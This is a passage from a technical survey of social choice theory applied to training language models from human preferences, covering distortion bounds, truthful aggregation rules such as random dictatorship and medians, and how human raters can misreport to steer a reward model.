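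The example requires comparison data very unlike what the starting model produces. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. In a representative case of RLHF with capped fitted rewards, the distortion is of order $\beta B$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the starting model. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order $\beta$, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. A developer can therefore avoid the exponential loss by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own responses.

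Losses on real preferences can be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey and colleagues used the ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and assumed that people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so $\beta$ was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. They measured distortion in six overlapping groups, including all participants, coffee experts and people with children. Under Nash learning, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28, compared with 1.27 when comparisons were noisy at $\beta = 4$.

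Choosing a coffee at random gave a ratio of 1.12. Nash learning had raised the population's average welfare but lowered it in several groups. A method that could treat groups differently reduced the ratio to 1.08. All these ratios are low partly because the policies and their benchmarks had to stay fairly close to an even mix of the four coffees.

### Replacing comparisons with threshold questions

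Honest raters can convey strength of preference without giving scores if the developer asks about thresholds instead of comparisons. Bhaskar and colleagues give each voter a random threshold between 0 and 1 and ask which alternatives are worth at least that much. A voter who values an alternative at 0.9 says yes 90% of the time. The chance of a yes equals the utility itself, so no curve distorts the total, and the share of yeses estimates average utility without bias.

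The thresholds have to be independent. Earlier researchers had given every voter the same random threshold, and the distortion of such methods is at least of order $\log m/\log\log m$. With independent thresholds on the unit-sum scale, the chosen alternatives achieve at least a share $1-\delta$ of the best possible welfare, with a probability of at least $1-1/n$, where

$$\delta = m^2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2mn)}{n}}.$$

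This formula also covers elections with several winners. For a single winner, the same argument gives $m$ in place of $m^2$. With ten alternatives and a million voters, the shortfall is then at most about 6%. In a second version, each voter answers one yes-or-no question about one alternative. This version also comes close to the optimum, though it needs more voters.

Voters do need to understand what a utility of 0.7 means, which a comparison doesn't require. They also have to answer honestly, and the method gives them no reason to. In the household medicines example, the ten raters, if honest, would give an average of 6 yeses to A, the plain answer, and 9.4 to B, the answer with a warning. But suppose one of the six raters who prefer A gets a threshold of 0.5. This rater values B at 0.9, so the honest response is yes, but a no would help A. If all six say no to B whatever their thresholds,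 A wins by 6 yeses to 4, and welfare falls from 9.4 to 6, just as it does when they exaggerate under range voting.

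## When the bound carries over to a reward signal

None of the voting theorems involves a reward model, so they apply to AI training only if training is a voting rule and the theorems' other assumptions hold.

### Training as a voting rule

For a single prompt, the policy is a lottery over the $m$ responses the model might give. Training as a whole turns $n$ people's reports into a lottery over $m$ alternatives, as a randomized voting rule does. The bounds restrict this map from reports to lotteries, so the type of reward model used in between doesn't matter. If honesty is always best for every rater, the map is a truthful rule, and its distortion can't be lower than that of the best truthful rule.

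Applying the bounds to comparisons takes an extra step, because the raters don't submit utilities. We can define a hypothetical rule in which they do, and a computer uses the Bradley-Terry formula to generate each rater's answers from those utilities, then trains the model on the answers. This rule takes scores and returns a lottery. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method truthful if a rater never gains by answering as someone with different utilities would. If the training method is truthful in this sense, so is the hypothetical rule, and the bounds for cardinal rules apply to it.

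The same argument extends the bound to some methods under which raters exaggerate. Suppose each rater has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. A rule could ask for utilities and carry out that strategy on the rater's behalf. Raters would then have no reason to lie, and the outcomes would match those that strategic raters produce under the original method. Economists call this the revelation principle. The argument doesn't apply to range voting, where a rater's best ballot depends on which alternatives are in contention.

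Pooled comparisons can provide an example. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers prompts with two possible responses each. The trained model picks between them with the Bradley-Terry probability for the fitted rewards. The paper assumes that utilities depend linearly on features of the responses and that the model faces the same mix of prompts as in training. Every rater then does exactly as well, on average, as if the model picked one of its raters at random for each prompt and copied that person's choice.

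Suppose the ten raters from the household medicines example compare only A, the plain answer, with B, the answer with a warning. If they answer honestly with Bradley-Terry noise, the six who prefer A choose it 52% of the time, and the four who prefer B choose A 27% of the time. The model then gives A 42% of the time, and expected welfare is 7.96. One of the six can raise that share by almost five percentage points by choosing A every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater in this setting always gains by exaggerating more. When all ten raters exaggerate fully, the model gives A 60% of the time and expected welfare falls to 7.36, the same as under random dictatorship.

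Pooled comparisons that led to a Borda count were also manipulable, but in a different way. The developer pushed the model towards the single response with the highest reward, so a rater could help A by falsely ranking C above B. Here, the model instead reproduces the raters' choices on each pair, and choosing the worse response in any pair only hurts the rater. The same fitted reward model can therefore be part of a rule that rewards false rankings or one that doesn't, depending on how the developer uses it.

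This also explains why two sources seem to disagree about majority voting. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to several people's comparisons as a preference aggregation rule, and warns that taking a majority vote on each comparison gives people a reason to misreport. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a majority vote on each prompt is truthful, but in their setting each prompt has only two responses, so the vote on that pair decides the outcome. When responses appear in several comparisons, the majorities can form a cycle, and the fallback rule for breaking the cycle gives people an opportunity to misreport.

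Voting rules' guarantees can carry over as well as their limits. A developer who wanted to use random dictatorship could train a separate model for each rater and draw one at random for every prompt. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give every rater the same expected utility as this random draw, or arbitrarily close to it, because a language model's answers are already random.

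The penalty for drifting from the starting model restricts the lotteries that training can produce. This restriction can't improve a method's distortion relative to the best response overall. But a developer may prefer to measure the loss against the best policy within the limit on drift, and the voting bounds don't apply to that measure. For example, if the limit is so tight that the policy can't move, ignoring the raters is both truthful and optimal by that measure.

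### What the theorems assume

The theorems rest on seven premises, some of which Bhaskar and Ghosh state outright.

| Premise in voting | Meaning in training |
|---|---|
| Voters care about the result | Raters care how the finished model will respond |
| Any pattern of utilities is possible | A rater may love one response and hate another that is nearly identical |
| No money changes hands | The developer can't pay for honest ratings or penalise dishonest ones |
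| Honesty is best whatever the others report | A rater doesn't have to guess what the other raters will do |
| Welfare is a sum on a common scale | A unit of utility counts equally for every rater |
| The worst case is what matters | Good results on typical ratings don't make up for bad results on unusual ones |
| There is one decision | Reports about one prompt don't affect the model's responses to others |

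Some of these premises are easy to drop in theory. More rules are truthful if utilities are linear in a few features, as Wojtowicz and colleagues assume. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists payment schemes that can elicit honest judgements even when nobody can check them. A method might also require only that honesty be nearly optimal for raters, or link decisions across many prompts.

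Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters want to influence the policy, which they consider more realistic than assuming that raters care about the reward estimates themselves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists users and red-teamers, who probe a model for failures, among those who may want to steer it. But a rater could also care about the reward model's whole ranking, for example if the developer will reuse the reward model to judge other models.

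Truthfulness is hard to achieve in that case too. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) studies rules that combine people's rankings into one, assuming each person wants the result to agree with their own ranking on as many pairs of alternatives as possible. With three alternatives, a truthful rule can treat everyone alike and respect every unanimous preference between two alternatives. No truthful rule can do both with five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, or with four alternatives and a number of voters that is a multiple of four. Lederer used a computer search to prove the base cases, and proof-checking software verified the theorem.

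Lederer also shows that under positional scoring rules, which include the Borda count, a voter who disagrees with the final ranking on every pair can sometimes gain by lying. However, the impossibility theorem covers only rules that don't use chance, so it doesn't rule out adopting the ranking of a randomly drawn rater, which would be truthful and would treat raters alike. The theorem also doesn't quantify how much welfare is lost by requiring truthfulness.

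The fourth premise is strict because it requires honesty to be best even against reports that nobody expects. Ehlers and colleagues consider a weaker standard, under which honesty has to be best only on average, given what a voter expects the others to report. They prove that choosing the alternative with the highest total utility fails even this standard under mild conditions, and so does every weighted version of that rule except dictatorship. But their voters have no common scale and can inflate all their scores at once, so the result doesn't show what happens on the unit-range scale.

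A common scale also needs a common zero. Suppose a prompt has two responses. One rater values the first at 1 and the second at 0, while nine raters value the first at 0 and the second at 0.1. The totals are 1 and 0.9. Random dictatorship picks the second response 90% of the time, so its expected welfare is 0.91, and the ratio of the higher total to that welfare is only about 1.1.

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead measure each rater's utility relative to a coin toss between the two responses, which has a welfare of 0.95 in this example. The best response then scores 0.05 and random dictatorship scores $-0.04$, so random dictatorship is worse than tossing a coin without consulting the raters. They prove that every random dictatorship has unbounded distortion on this measure. A developer can't use the Bradley-Terry model to determine the right zero point, because the model uses only the gaps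 between rewards. Any claim that a method achieves a certain fraction of the best possible welfare therefore depends on a choice of zero point that the raters' comparisons don't determine.

### A bound based on the number of raters

Bounds from voting theory usually grow with the number of alternatives, but Kleine Buening and colleagues state one for RLHF that depends on the number of raters, $n$. According to their Theorem 3.5, the worst-case shortfall in average welfare under any truthful method is at least $(n-1)/n$, however much data the developer has. Corollary 3.6 restates this as a ratio: no truthful method can guarantee more than $1/n$ of the best possible welfare. With ten raters, the guarantee would be at most a tenth, which is a distortion of at least 10.

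The proof in their appendix turns an election into a training problem. Each response gets its own feature, so a rater's weights can represent any utilities. Each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0.

The part of the proof that covers deterministic methods is sound. If such a method can choose at least three responses, one rater is a dictator by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. With ten raters, the other nine may all rank the dictator's favourite last and the same other response first. If the dictator ranks that response a close second, its welfare is almost 10, while the favourite's is about 1. A method that can choose only one or two responses does even worse, as in an election.

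But trained policies are seldom deterministic. The drift penalty keeps the probability of every response the starting model could give above zero. Even without a penalty, the policy depends on a finite sample of noisy answers, so it could be different if the same raters answered again.

For policies that use chance, Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Gibbard's 1978 theorem and describe every truthful rule as a mixture of dictatorships and two-alternative rules. In their example, every rater has a different favourite but the same second choice. Dictatorships never pick that shared second choice, and two-alternative rules rarely do when many responses could have been the second choice. Expected welfare is therefore close to 1 when it could have been almost $n$.

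However, Gibbard's 1977 theorem for ordinal rules also allows one-voter rules that aren't dictatorships. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen give the example of a rule that elects each of a voter's top two alternatives with probability 1/2. If a developer applies this rule to a randomly drawn rater, the compromise in the difficult example wins half the time. With ten raters, expected welfare is about $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$. The distortion on these ballots is about 1.8 instead of 10, and it stays below 2 for any number of raters.

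A second gap is that the proof considers only one set of utilities for each ranking. A truthful method that uses scores may not behave like a truthful ordinal rule on those utilities, and then neither version of Gibbard's theorem describes it. The quadratic lottery, for example, is neither a dictatorship nor a two-alternative rule.

### Repairing the proof

The ratio in Corollary 3.6 still holds for all truthful methods if utilities are nonnegative and have no common scale, and there are at least as many responses as raters. The proof does not rely on a characterisation of truthful rules.

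The argument is the same as the earlier one about 100 voters with weak favourites, but with $n$ raters. Some rater's favourite wins with probability at most $1/n$. Because the rule is truthful, that probability can't rise even if the rater comes to value that favourite at 1. The other favourites have almost no value, so the distortion approaches $n$.

Random dictatorship achieves this limit. Let $t_i$ be rater $i$'s favourite and $a^*$ the utilitarian optimum. If each rater is equally likely to be the dictator, then

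$$\mathbb{E}[\text{welfare}] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{SW}(t_i) \;\ge\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i(t_i) \;\ge\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i(a^*) = \frac{\mathrm{SW}(a^*)}{n}.$$

The first inequality drops what the other raters get from the dictator's favourite, which can't be negative. The second holds because nobody likes $a^*$ more than their own favourite.

The bound in Corollary 3.6 doesn't include the number of responses, $m$, but the welfare a policy can guarantee depends on it. Picking one of the $m$ responses at random yields their average welfare, which is at least $\mathrm{SW}(a^*)/m$. If 100 raters judge a shortlist of four responses, a random pick guarantees a quarter of the best possible welfare, but the corollary would cap the guarantee at a hundredth. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof for random policies avoids this conflict only by adding as many responses as it needs.

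When there are fewer responses than raters, the repaired argument uses $m$ raters with different favourites, makes the others indifferent, and gives a distortion of $m$. So without a common scale, the lowest distortion that any truthful rule can guarantee is exactly the smaller of $n$ and $m$. A developer can achieve this by using random dictatorship when there are fewer raters than responses, and picking a response at random otherwise.

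The repair supports the ratio in the corollary, but not the shortfall in Theorem 3.5. In the example with weak favourites, the best response is worth 1 to one rater and 0 to the others, so its average welfare is $1/n$. The shortfall can't exceed that, but under the theorem it would be close to 1 for large $n$.

### Raters on a common scale

A common scale rules out the example with weak favourites. On the unit-range scale, every rater's favourite is worth 1, but we can still adapt the example of the popular alternative in eleventh place by keeping only its block voters. Suppose each of the $n$ raters has a separate block of $k$ responses that they value at almost 1. Every rater values one further response, X, very slightly less than those in their own block, and everything else at almost 0. X then has a welfare of about $n$, and every other response has about 1.

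As before, a truthful rule that draws one rater and treats responses alike elects X with a probability of at most $1/(k+1)$. A random pair of responses includes X even less often if there are at least three raters and $k$ is above 1. By Gibbard's 1977 theorem, the distortion of every truthful ordinal rule is at least about

$$\frac{n(k+1)}{n+k}.$$

With ten raters, this is 5.5 for blocks of ten, 9.2 for blocks of 100 and 9.9 for blocks of 1,000. The bound of $n$ is right for these rules in the limit, but even with only ten raters, getting close to it takes about a thousand responses. The calculation also covers rules that use the scores of one randomly drawn rater.

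On the unit-sum scale, Bhaskar and Ghosh's bound of order $\sqrt m$ comes from an example that leads to a similar result for every truthful rule. With ten raters and blocks of ten responses, the distortion was 5.3. It rises to 9.2 with blocks of 100 and approaches 10 as the blocks grow.

The table shows the lowest distortion that truthful rules can guarantee for a fixed number of raters, $n$, regardless of the number of responses.

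| Scale | Truthful rules | Lowest distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative, no common scale | all | $n$ |
| Unit-sum | all | $n$ |
| Unit-range | those that use only rankings, or one random rater's scores | $n$ |
| Unit-range | those that combine several raters' scores | unknown, but at most $n$ |

For the last row, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's argument, which is based on assigning items to people, gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt n$ if raters can be indifferent between responses. In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues described finding an explicit characterisation of truthful rules for lotteries as a long-standing open problem.

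### Which number matters in training

The bounds in $n$ and the bounds in $m$ are consistent because they describe opposite extremes. The $m^{2/3}$ bound on the unit-range scale requires many raters, and its bad example with 1,001 responses uses 1,100 raters. The bound of $n$ requires many responses. In between, a developer can use whichever guarantee is better. For 1,000 responses, the variant of Lee's rule that Ebadian and colleagues analysed guarantees a distortion of at most 400, so random dictatorship has the better guarantee if there are fewer than 400 raters.

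In Nvidia's data, three to five people judged most pairs of responses. If only their welfare counts, random dictatorship guarantees at least a fifth of the best possible welfare. But a developer usually wants the model to serve everybody who will use it, and Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters are representative of that population. If welfare is summed over a million users, $n$ is a million, however few of them rate a given prompt, and random dictatorship guarantees only a millionth of the best possible welfare.

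Lee's rule is more useful here because it needs a ranking from only one person per prompt, drawn at random from the population. Its guarantee of order $m^{2/3}$ still covers the whole population. That person must rank enough responses to identify their top $m^{1/3}$.

The size of $m$ depends on what the developer counts as a possible response. If every ten-word sequence from a thousand-word vocabulary counts, $m$ is $10^{30}$ and $m^{2/3}$ is $10^{20}$. A worst-case guarantee of this size is useless. But the examples behind it require raters to hold unrelated opinions about vast numbers of texts, including texts that differ by one word, which raters who judge responses by a few features can't do.

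A shortlist makes $m$ small without any assumption about raters' tastes. With three responses and many raters on the unit-range scale, a truthful rule can keep the distortion below 1.52. However, this distortion is measured against the best response on the shortlist, which may be much worse than the best one the model could give. The developer also has to draw up the shortlist without using the raters' reports, because otherwise raters could lie to keep a strong rival to their favorite off it.

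The welfare loss may be much smaller for real disagreements than in the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from their choices in four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas for driverless cars, and responses from language models (2,387 people). Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the optimal welfare in all four, and it lost less where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which option was better but differed in how much they cared. In the other two datasets they often disagreed, but not in the worst-case pattern, where a small group with intense preferences faces a large majority with weak opposing ones.

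## Rewards with structure: features, medians and distances

Bounds that depend on the number of responses, $m$, are of very little use to a developer when every possible text counts as a response. If raters judge responses by a few features, such as length or caution, the number of features, $d$, matters instead.

### Bounds in the number of features

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) study this case in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*. Each response has $d$ nonnegative features that add up to 1, and each rater has $d$ nonnegative weights that add up to 1. As in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a rater's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. They also assume that the responses are varied enough that every rater's weights are a weighted average of the responses' features. Every rater then has utility of at least $1/d$ for some response.

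| Rule | Truthful? | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule for honest rankings | no | order $\sqrt d$ |
| Fixed lottery that ignores the raters | yes | at most $d$ |
| Random dictatorship | yes | between order $d$ and order $d^3$ |
| Harmonic rule | yes | no limit in terms of $d$ |

The best rule for honest rankings adapts the stable lotteries of Ebadian and colleagues, and the developer has to know the responses' features to use it.

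The harmonic rule, which was nearly the best truthful rule on the unit-sum scale, does badly here when many responses are near-duplicates. Suppose there are two features and all raters care only about the first. One response has the first feature, and 999,999 near-identical responses have only the second. Every rater prefers the response with the first feature, and random dictatorship always picks it. The harmonic rule picks it about 3.5% of the time, which gives a distortion of about 29.

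The $\sqrt m$ bound for truthful rules carries over as a $\sqrt d$ bound. If each of $d$ responses has its own feature, with a value of 1 on that feature and 0 on the rest, a rater's utility for a response is the weight on its feature. Since the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, this is the unit-sum scale with $m = d$, and Bhaskar and Ghosh's bound applies to every truthful rule, including those that use scores. With 100 features the distortion is at least 5.3. The bound still holds with more than $d$ responses, because the extra ones might all be duplicates of the first $d$, and a truthful rule remains truthful if we add up the probabilities of identical responses. In the same special case, truthful rules that use only rankings have a distortion of at least order $\sqrt{d\log d}$, so the best rule in the table can't be truthful.

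The fixed lottery shows that a truthful rule can keep the distortion to $d$. Every lottery over responses has average features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and the developer chooses the lottery that makes their product as large as possible. A rater's weights $v_1, \dots, v_d$ are themselves an achievable average, so moving the lottery slightly towards them can't increase the product. This implies that $\sum_j v_j/x_j \le d$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

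$$1 = \Big(\sum_j v_j\Big)^2 \;\le\; \Big(\sum_j \frac{v_j}{x_j}\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_j x_j\Big) \;\le\; d\sum_j v_j x_j.$$

The last sum is the rater's expected utility, so every rater gets at least $1/d$, and nobody could get more than 1.

Random dictatorship has a weaker guarantee, but it doesn't require the developer to know any features. Each rater's favourite is worth at least $1/d$ to them, so at least one feature contributes $1/d^2$ or more. If the raters are sorted into $d$ groups by such a feature, then in any pair from the same group, at least one rater gets $1/d^2$ or more from the other's favourite. Two random raters share a group with probability at least $1/d$, so expected utility is at least $1/(2d^3)$ per rater. The worst-case distortion may be much lower than this bound implies, but it is at least of order $d$, because it is $d-1$ in Ge and colleagues' version of the earlier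 example, where groups have different favourites but the same second choice.

With 100 features, the best truthful rule has a distortion between 5.3 and 100, however many responses there are. Ge and colleagues leave strategic voters to later work and don't narrow this range. A guarantee of 100 is far better than the $10^{20}$ that comes from counting ten-word texts, but it is still modest, because a developer can get it without asking raters anything.

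The exponent also depends on the scale, as it did for elections. Suppose the squares of the weights add up to 1, and so do the squares of the features. With 1,000 features, ten raters can each put a weight of 0.1 on a separate block of 100 features. The earlier block argument then gives a distortion of 5.3, compared with about 16 on the sum-to-1 scale. In general, this bound is of order $d^{1/3}$.

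Real rankings may lead to smaller losses than the worst case. Ge and colleagues took rankings of films and of statements about abortion, and calculated the smallest loss that a rule could guarantee given only those rankings. This loss fell as they described the options with more features, even though the theoretical lower bound rises with $d$. Their calculation assumes honest rankings.

### Medians for raters who want accurate predictions

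Truthfulness requires giving up much less welfare if raters want something other than a good response. In 1980 Hervé Moulin studied people who each want a single number to be as close as possible to their own ideal. A rater fits this description if they want the predicted reward for a response to match the score they think it deserves.

The median is truthful for such raters. Suppose three of them think a response deserves 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The median is 0.5. The third rater would like it higher, but reporting 1 changes nothing, and reporting less than 0.5 lowers it. If the developer used the average instead, reporting 1 would raise the result. With an even number of raters, taking the midpoint of the middle two reports is not truthful. If two raters have ideals of 0.2 and 0.6, the midpoint is 0.4, and the first can lower it to 0.3 by reporting 0. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric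 Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes Moulin's solution, which is in essence to add a fictitious voter with a fixed report.

A reward model has to predict scores for many responses from their features. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, extend the median to this problem. Each rater scores one response and wants the model's prediction for that response to be close to their true score. The developer picks the $d$ coefficients that minimise

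$$\sum_i \sqrt{\tau_i}\,\big|y_i - \hat y_i\big|,$$

where $y_i$ is the score, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\tau_i$ the response's leverage, which is how much an ordinary least-squares prediction rises when that response's own score rises by 1. As with a median, a rater whose score is already above the prediction can't raise the prediction by going higher.

The total squared error is at most $d+1$ times the smallest possible value, $E$. The errors split into two parts, one that depends on the choice of coefficients and one that doesn't. The second part contributes at most $E$. The length of the first part is at most the weighted sum above. That sum is no larger for the chosen coefficients than for the least-squares ones, where it is at most $\sqrt{dE}$ because the leverages add up to $d$. So the first part contributes at most $dE$.

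No deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a smaller factor. Whether randomness helps depends on how raters weigh errors of different sizes. If they care about the absolute error, a randomized rule brings the factor below 2 for any $d$. For a single number, the rule uses the average half the time and a random rater's score otherwise. A rater who overstates by 0.1 moves the average of $n$ scores by $0.1/n$, but the chance of being the rater drawn creates an equally large expected loss. If raters care about the squared error, randomness doesn't improve on $d+1$.

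Some evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. Huang and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Javier Perote and coauthors, in which participants misreported more under least squares than under a truthful alternative.

Another approach, which can work without money, adjusts each rater's influence over time. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) weights workers' answers and aims to give workers more long-term influence, or more pay, for honest answers than for false ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a related method by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan as a search for the most accurate rater. That makes sense for questions with a right answer, but when raters simply want different things from a chatbot, none of them is more accurate than the others.

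### When raters care which response wins

Median aggregation is no longer truthful once raters care about which response the model gives. Suppose three raters score two responses, and the developer trains the model to give the one with the higher median score.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Rater 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Rater 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Median if Rater 1 scores A at 0 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

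With honest scores A wins, but Rater 1 slightly prefers B. By scoring A at 0, Rater 1 lowers A's median to 0.2 and B wins. A rater who wanted accurate predictions would never do this, because it moves the prediction for A further from Rater 1's honest score of 0.5. Rater 1 gains only 0.05, and welfare falls from 1.6 to 1.3.

Rescaling doesn't fix this. We can add three more responses, each worth 1 to a different rater and 0 to the other two. Every ballot then runs from 0 to 1, the new responses all have a median of 0, and the lie still works.

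The median can also lose welfare when nobody lies. For the ten raters who judged the answer about household medicines, the median score is 1 for A, the plain answer, and 0.9 for B, the answer with a warning. A wins, and welfare is 6 instead of 9.4, the same result that four exaggerating raters produced under range voting.

### Taking medians of feature weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues nevertheless build a training method on the median, for raters who do care how the model responds. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates it uses. It has four steps:

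1. Fit a separate set of $d$ feature weights to each rater's $s$ comparisons, choosing the weights that make that rater's answers most probable.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, which contains the rater's reported weights with high probability. Its size is of order $\sqrt{d/s}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across raters. Do this for every combination of weights in the confidence regions, which gives a set of possible medians.
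4. Score each policy by its lowest average reward under any of these medians, and train the model towards the policy with the highest score.

The method also needs an assumption about what the model can do. Every policy produces responses with some average length, average formality and so on. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the achievable averages form a box, which means the developer can set each average anywhere within its range without affecting the others.

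Under this assumption, the best policy maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. Each feature is then decided by a majority vote between more of it and less of it, and the $1/n$ limit no longer applies. Suppose a rater likes formality. If the median weight is already positive, the rater has what they want. If it is negative, the rater's own weight is above it, and raising that weight further can't change the median. Honesty is therefore always best when raters can report their weights directly.

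In the example with three raters, suppose A and B each have their own feature. The raters' utilities are then their feature weights, and the method compares the same medians as before. But a policy that gives A more often has to give B less often, so the two features can't vary independently. Without a box, Rater 1 can profit from lying.

Many real features have this problem too. For example, a response can't be both very thorough and very short. A result from Wojtowicz and colleagues suggests how demanding the assumption is. They show that with two possible responses to each prompt, the achievable averages form a zonotope, a shape built by adding up one line segment per prompt. Each segment points in the direction in which the prompt's two responses differ. The zonotope is a box lined up with the features only if each prompt's two responses differ in only one feature.

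The assumption is also nearly the opposite of Ge and colleagues' model, in which features add up to 1, so more of one means less of another, and raters disagree about the trade-off. If a developer could instead set every feature independently and all weights were nonnegative, every rater would want every feature turned up. With a box, raters conflict only when some like a feature that others dislike.

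With comparisons instead of direct reports, honesty is only approximately optimal, because an estimation error can give a median the wrong sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues bound a rater's possible gain by a multiple of

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(n/\delta)}{s}},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor $\kappa$ is large if the rater's comparisons reveal little about features on which possible policies differ. For fixed $\kappa$, a rater who answers 100 times as many questions has about a tenth as much to gain by lying.

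### From the median to the average

The welfare guarantee is less secure. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the shortfall in average welfare is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac dn} + \kappa^*\, n\sqrt{\frac ds},$$

again ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the comparisons cover the optimal policy. The first term covers the difference between the median weights, which the method uses, and the average weights, which determine welfare. It shrinks as the number of raters grows, so with enough data the method should approach the best possible welfare.

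Suppose 51 of 100 raters give one feature, safety warnings, a weight of 0, and the other 49 give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.49 but the median is 0, so the developer would train the model as if nobody cared about warnings. If the 51 find warnings very slightly annoying, with a weight of $-0.01$, the median is $-0.01$ and the model never gives any. Average welfare is then 0, whereas always giving warnings would yield about 0.485. The shortfall is the same with a million raters in the same proportions.

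Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters' weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, and weights of 0 and 1 satisfy this. The error is in a lemma about how far the median can be from the average. Its proof requires that well under half of raters have weights a given distance to one side of the average, but in this example 51% have weights 0.49 below it. The guarantee holds if the weights are distributed symmetrically, since the median and the average then coincide in a large population. If the distribution is lopsided, the first term has to include the gap between the median and the average, which doesn't shrink as more raters join. The error affects only the welfare guarantee, because the bound on what a rater can gain by lying doesn't use the lemma.

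A majority vote doesn't account for how much people care, so voting on each feature has the same weakness as voting on whole responses. Letting a randomly drawn rater decide whether to include warnings would also be truthful. The model would then include warnings 49% of the time, for an average welfare of about 0.24.

The second term grows with $n$, which is a practical worry. With 100 raters, ten features and all constants set to 1, reducing the shortfall to 0.1 would take ten million comparisons from each rater. The factor of $n$ may come only from the proof, which changes the raters' estimates one at a time and adds up the effects. A median cannot move further than the largest change in any single estimate, so a sharper argument could probably avoid much of this factor.

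### The geometric median

Taking a separate median for each feature can give a result unlike any rater's report. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention three people with weights of $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The median for every feature is 0, so a reward model with those weights would score every output zero. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone's reports, is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ here, the same as the average.

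With one feature, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With two or more, it isn't truthful, even when people only want the result to be close to their own weights. Each report pulls on the result with the same force, however far away it is, so lying can change only the direction of the pull. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example in which one of three voters gets the result up to 1.15 times closer by lying. They also prove that this factor has no upper bound across all sets of reports.

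A limit does exist for large groups whose reports come from a smooth distribution. It depends on how unevenly the result responds to a small pull in different directions. If it moves $\Lambda$ times as far in the most responsive direction as in the least responsive one, the largest gain is a factor of

$$\frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt\Lambda}.$$

This is 1.25 when $\Lambda$ is 4 and about 5 when $\Lambda$ is 100. The result moves most easily along features on which people are polarised, so they gain by exaggerating their views on those features. If everyone does so, the reports become even more polarised, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in which people effectively ignore every other feature.

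To limit manipulation, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose rescaling the features before taking the geometric median, so that pulls along polarised features count for less. With the right rescaling, the possible gain from misreporting vanishes in large groups for voters who share the same view of which features matter most. They leave open whether a suitable rescaling always exists and how to compute it.

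When people judge outcomes by distance, the coordinate-wise median is hard to replace. Kim and Roush proved in 1984 that with two features, every truthful rule that treats people alike and responds continuously to their reports is a version of it. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) finds that it is the best such rule for minimizing total distance in two dimensions. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) covers deterministic rules in any number of dimensions and derives continuity from the requirement that a point everyone reports must win.

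### When utility is distance

Theorists have also studied elections in which voters and alternatives are points in a space, and voters want the winner to be close to them. The winner must come from a fixed list, such as a shortlist of responses, and the goal is to keep the total distance from voters to the winner small. *On Voting and Facility Location* (Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, 2016) compares this total with the smallest possible total. The table gives the best ratios when voters and alternatives are all on a line, such as a left-right scale.

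| Ballots | Honest voters, no chance | Honest voters, with chance | Truthful, no chance | Truthful, with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Favourites only | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

None of these numbers grows with the number of voters or alternatives. Requiring truthfulness does not worsen them if voters only name their favourites, and knowing exact positions does not help a truthful rule.

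An example with two alternatives shows where the 3 and the 2 come from. A is at 0 and B is at 1, half the voters are just to the left of 0.5, and the other half are at 1, so the vote is tied. The average distance is 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B, so a rule that breaks the tie in favour of A gives three times the distance to B. A coin toss gives an average of 0.5, which is twice the distance to B. To achieve a factor of 2 with more alternatives, Feldman and colleagues choose the favourite of a randomly drawn voter, with a higher probability of drawing voters near the middle of the line.

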